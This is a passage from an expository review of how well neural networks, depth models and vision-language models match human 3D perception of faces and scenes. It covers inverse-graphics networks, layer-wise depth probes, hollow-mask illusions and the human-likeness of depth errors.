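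This comparison gives the inverse-graphics network an advantage, because it had learned to output the direction of the light, while VGG had learned to give the same answer for a person in any light. Yildirim and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary network trained to estimate light or depth might also match the human ratings. They consider it significant that their network never trained on hollow faces or depth ratings, though it did learn the full shape from which they calculated depth.

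They also asked people whether two pictures showed the same person. Both networks predicted people's answers about equally well for ordinary rendered faces. The inverse-graphics network did better when the second picture was a grey sculpture or a distorted flat face. Its correlation with people's answers was 0.62 for the sculptures and 0.55 for the flat faces. Part of this advantage may come from its separate numbers for shape and colouring, because the researchers could choose how much weight to give each. The best weight for shape ranged from 0.43 for the flat faces to 0.98 for the sculptures.

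Their network reproduced the overall pattern in recordings from face-processing areas of the macaque brain with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.36 for VGG. Each correlation is based on only nine values, three for each of three processing stages. These values summarize how responses depend on identity and viewpoint, so a good match doesn't establish that the brain stores the same 3D shape. Neuroscience News' *Inverse Graphics* reports that a later network of this kind, trained on bodies, matched activity in two other macaque regions.

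A newer study, *Human face perception reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026), is more favorable to recognition training. The researchers compared six networks with the same architecture but different training. They asked 864 people to arrange pairs of faces by how different the two faces in each pair looked. All six networks predicted the arrangements about equally well for randomly chosen frontal faces. The researchers then searched for pairs on which the networks disagreed.

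On these harder pairs, which network did best depended on the type of picture. For computer-generated faces in varied poses, the inverse-graphics network tied for best with a network that had learned to reconstruct real photographs. For photorealistic faces, a network trained to identify real people did best, followed by an ordinary ImageNet classifier. So a network can judge faces much as people do without having learned to output a 3D shape, and training on realistic pictures may matter as much as training on geometry.

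An ImageNet classifier may still be poor at telling shapes apart by geometry alone. *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape* describes one that struggled to distinguish face shapes when pose and lighting varied. It did better when the faces also had skin colour and some texture.

### Relief in the middle layers, depth in the last

*Revisiting Marr in Face* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) looked for depth at different layers of face-processing networks. The vision scientist David Marr had proposed that the brain starts with a flat description of the image, then works out the directions of visible surfaces and finally represents the whole object in 3D. To see whether networks do something similar, the researchers added a probe at three levels. The probe outputs a depth map, surface colours, a viewpoint and lighting, which a graphics program uses to redraw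 the face.

The researchers scored how much depth varied within each face, and took 15 as the threshold for a full 3D shape:

| Network | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.21 | 2.59 | 15.4 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 1.12 | 18.4 |
| Vision transformer | 0.18 | 0.76 | 18.7 |

At the middle level, the surface had edges and slopes but stayed shallow, like a low-relief carving. Only the high level had the depth of a real head. When Zhu and colleagues trained a network only on frontal faces, or only on profiles from a single angle, even its high level produced only a shallow relief.

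Zhu and colleagues trained these networks to redraw the pictures through the probes, rather than to recognise faces, so the probes were not reading depth from frozen features. The experiment shows how a network organises depth when its training rewards a 3D reconstruction, but not what a face-recognition network contains.

The flat low-level result is also ambiguous, because a probe with the right colours can redraw a small part of the face on a flat surface. A 3D shape is more useful when the pictures come from many directions, since one head can then account for many views. That explains why varied viewpoints mattered, but a network trained on them won't necessarily form such a shape.

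### Hollow masks and Ames rooms

No one seems to have published a test of current depth models on a hollow mask, which would be the obvious next step, or on the trapezoidal Ames room. Yao and colleagues plan to add more kinds of illusion to their real test scenes.

A test with hollow objects could separate the two explanations of the human illusion from a third, the assumption that light comes from above. They predict different depth maps:

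| Picture | Knowledge of faces | General convexity bias | Light-from-above bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright hollow face, light from above | Convex | Convex | Hollow |
| Upright hollow face, light from below | Convex | Convex | Convex |
| Upside-down hollow face, light from above | Convex less often | Convex | Hollow |
| Hollow mould of an unfamiliar object, light from above | No preference | Convex | Hollow |

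Models may well differ from one another, since in the earlier experiments on ambiguous shading, Marigold tended to output hollows while Depth Anything tended to output bumps. The alignment before scoring must therefore keep a positive scale, because a negative one would turn hollows into bumps and bumps into hollows. For vision-language models, hollow moulds of unfamiliar objects would be better than the famous mask, which might trigger a memorised answer, as in Ullman's test.

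An Ames room would test whether a model represents the parts of a scene consistently. Suppose two people, both 1.70 metres tall, stand in its far corners, one 3 metres from the camera and the other 6 metres away. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, they are 567 and 283 pixels tall in the image. If a model outputs a rectangular room with both corners 4 metres away, people in those corners would have to be 2.27 and 1.13 metres tall to match the image. A model that represents one coherent room should place both people at 4 metres. If it instead uses their familiar size and places them at 3 and 6 metres, one will be in front of the back wall it output and the other behind it.

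### Errors in ordinary photographs

Illusions are rare, so a broader comparison needs everyday scenes. In *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, Kubota and Fukiage (2025) asked people to estimate the distance from the camera to 16 points, four at a time, in photographs of 652 street scenes from KITTI and 654 indoor scenes from NYUv2. After excluding unreliable participants, the researchers had about 18 or 19 estimates per point from around 3,000 people. They compared the average estimates with the outputs of 69 depth models.

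People and models will agree to some extent simply because both roughly follow the true distances. To remove this agreement, Kubota and Fukiage used a partial correlation:

r = (r_HM − r_HT × r_MT) / √((1 − r_HT²)(1 − r_MT²))

Here r_HM is the correlation between human and model estimates, and r_HT and r_MT are the correlations of the human and model estimates with the true distances. If r_HT is 0.90, r_MT is 0.95 and r_HM is 0.90, the partial correlation between human and model estimates, controlling for true distance, is only 0.33, because most of their apparent agreement comes from both being correlated with the true distances.

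Human errors were very consistent. The errors of two random halves of the participants had a partial correlation of 0.94 for streets and 0.96 for rooms, after a correction for the smaller groups. Most models' errors correlated positively with human errors, but much more weakly.

In both datasets, the models most similar to people had intermediate accuracy. The most accurate models' errors resembled each other more than they resembled people's errors, even though the models differed in architecture and training.

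Kubota and Fukiage suggest that training for physical accuracy pushes models towards similar errors, while people learn how to use depth cues by living in the world. Errors in the measured distances might also make the models' errors look similar. If a sensor reads 10 centimetres too far at some point, every model that outputs the true distance there will appear to be wrong by the same 10 centimetres. As models improve, sensor errors could account for a larger share of their remaining apparent errors.

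A model's similarity to people in one dataset also only weakly predicted its similarity in the other. The correlation between the two scores was 0.28, so one accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. If similar errors came from a generally human-like way of representing depth, a model's score on streets should better predict its score on rooms.

### What sixteen points leave out

The comparison uses too few points to identify a shape in any one photograph. With 16 points and one controlled variable, a partial correlation near zero has a typical sampling error of about 0.29. Averaging over more than 600 photographs reduces this to about 0.01, which is small enough to compare models overall. But the average doesn't show whether a person and a model interpreted a particular room in the same way.

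Differences in tilt could also distort the similarity score. The method allows for differences in scale and shift but not tilt, and experiments on pictorial relief found that people who see otherwise the same relief can differ greatly in its tilt. A model might represent the same relief as people do, but with a different tilt, and get a low score. Or if both people and a model place the lower part of every picture too close, that shared tilt alone could give a positive score. Controlling for the horizontal and vertical positions of the points would help separate tilt from the finer shape.

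The researchers also found that people and models both underestimate large distances. This compression isn't linear, so scaling and shifting the estimates can't remove it completely, and it may account for part of the similarity between people and models. A model could learn it without representing any room, by keeping its estimates for uncertain, distant points close to the average.

Kubota and Fukiage warn that models may make human-like errors while using different cues or representations. They recommend testing models on scenes where the cues vary separately.

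### Seeing what someone else can see

A task that depends on how several objects are arranged should reveal more than distances at separate points do. In *The 3D-PC*, Linsley, Zhou and colleagues (2024) placed a green camera and a red ball in realistic 3D scenes. One task was to decide whether the camera was closer to the viewer than the ball, and the other was to decide whether anything blocked the camera's view of the ball.

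The first task needs only two distances, while the second depends on the layout of the space between the objects. Suppose the camera is 2 metres away and 1 metre to the left, and the ball is 4 metres away and 1 metre to the right. A narrow post in the middle blocks the view between them if it is 3 metres away but not if it is 3.5 metres away, and the camera is closer than the ball in both cases.

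Linsley and colleagues tested 327 networks, mostly by training linear probes on their features. The networks date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current models.

| Task | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer | 74.7% | 15 within the range of human accuracy, three above it |
| Can the camera see the ball, linear probe or written answer | 86.8% | 53.8% for the best |
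| The same question after fine-tuning | 86.8% | Four at human level |
| New scenes with small, controlled movements | 87% | 66% for the best fine-tuned network |

The line-of-sight task was easier than the depth-order task for people but much harder for the networks. Networks that were better at classifying ImageNet photographs also tended to be better at depth order, with a correlation of 0.66, but the correlation for line of sight was only 0.34.

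For the last row, the researchers kept the viewpoint fixed and moved the green camera and the ball past an obstacle. Fine-tuned networks focused on the right objects but often gave the wrong answer. Linsley and colleagues conclude that these networks relied on the objects' size and position, while people traced the line of sight. The gap between the networks and people is large, but the human figure comes from only three participants.

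A network that scores low here may still represent a definite layout. A linear probe may be too simple to work out whether three positions lie on one line, even if the features specify all three. Fine-tuning can teach the network that calculation, but it can also teach it a shortcut that works only in the training scenes. To check for the layout itself, a researcher could read out the positions of the camera, ball and obstacle from the features and calculate the line of sight separately. If that calculation gives the right answers, the network has the layout but doesn't use it.

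### Why the same error can have different causes

People and models learn from many of the same regularities. People judge distance partly by height in the picture. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) finds that many vision-language models also use this cue, and that some use apparent size as well. Zou and Marttinen found that misleading height reduced accuracy more than misleading size in eight of 11 models, and that extra training on spatial tasks did not remove the effect. A person and a model could easily acquire the same bias without representing the same shape internally.

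Shading can also help both people and networks without playing the same role in each. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, adding shading and other 3D cues increased networks' accuracy at recognising shapes from 35% to 45%, and people's from 87% to 92%. The study raises the possibility that, for networks, shading works like another surface pattern that makes the test pictures look more like familiar ones.

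A perfect match between a model's errors and a person's could mislead. Suppose a ball 20 centimetres wide is floating above the pavement in the chalk example, 3 metres from the camera. The bottom of the ball is 75 centimetres above the ground, so it appears 250 rows below the image centre. The pavement at that row is 1500/250 = 6 metres away. A person who thinks the ball is resting on the ground will say 6 metres, and so will a model that only converts height in the image into distance.

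The person's mistake also affects how wide they judge the ball to be, because a ball 6 metres away has to be 40 centimetres wide to look as large. If the model represents the same false scene, a size readout should also give 40 centimetres. If the model uses only the row, its size estimate need not change with the distance.

A shadow could then help tell the two explanations apart. If there were a clear shadow on the pavement 3 metres away, directly below the ball, a person would probably see the ball as floating. If a model represents one coherent scene, its estimate of the ball's distance should fall from 6 metres to 3, and its estimate of the ball's width from 40 centimetres to 20. A model that relies only on the row would still place the ball 6 metres away.
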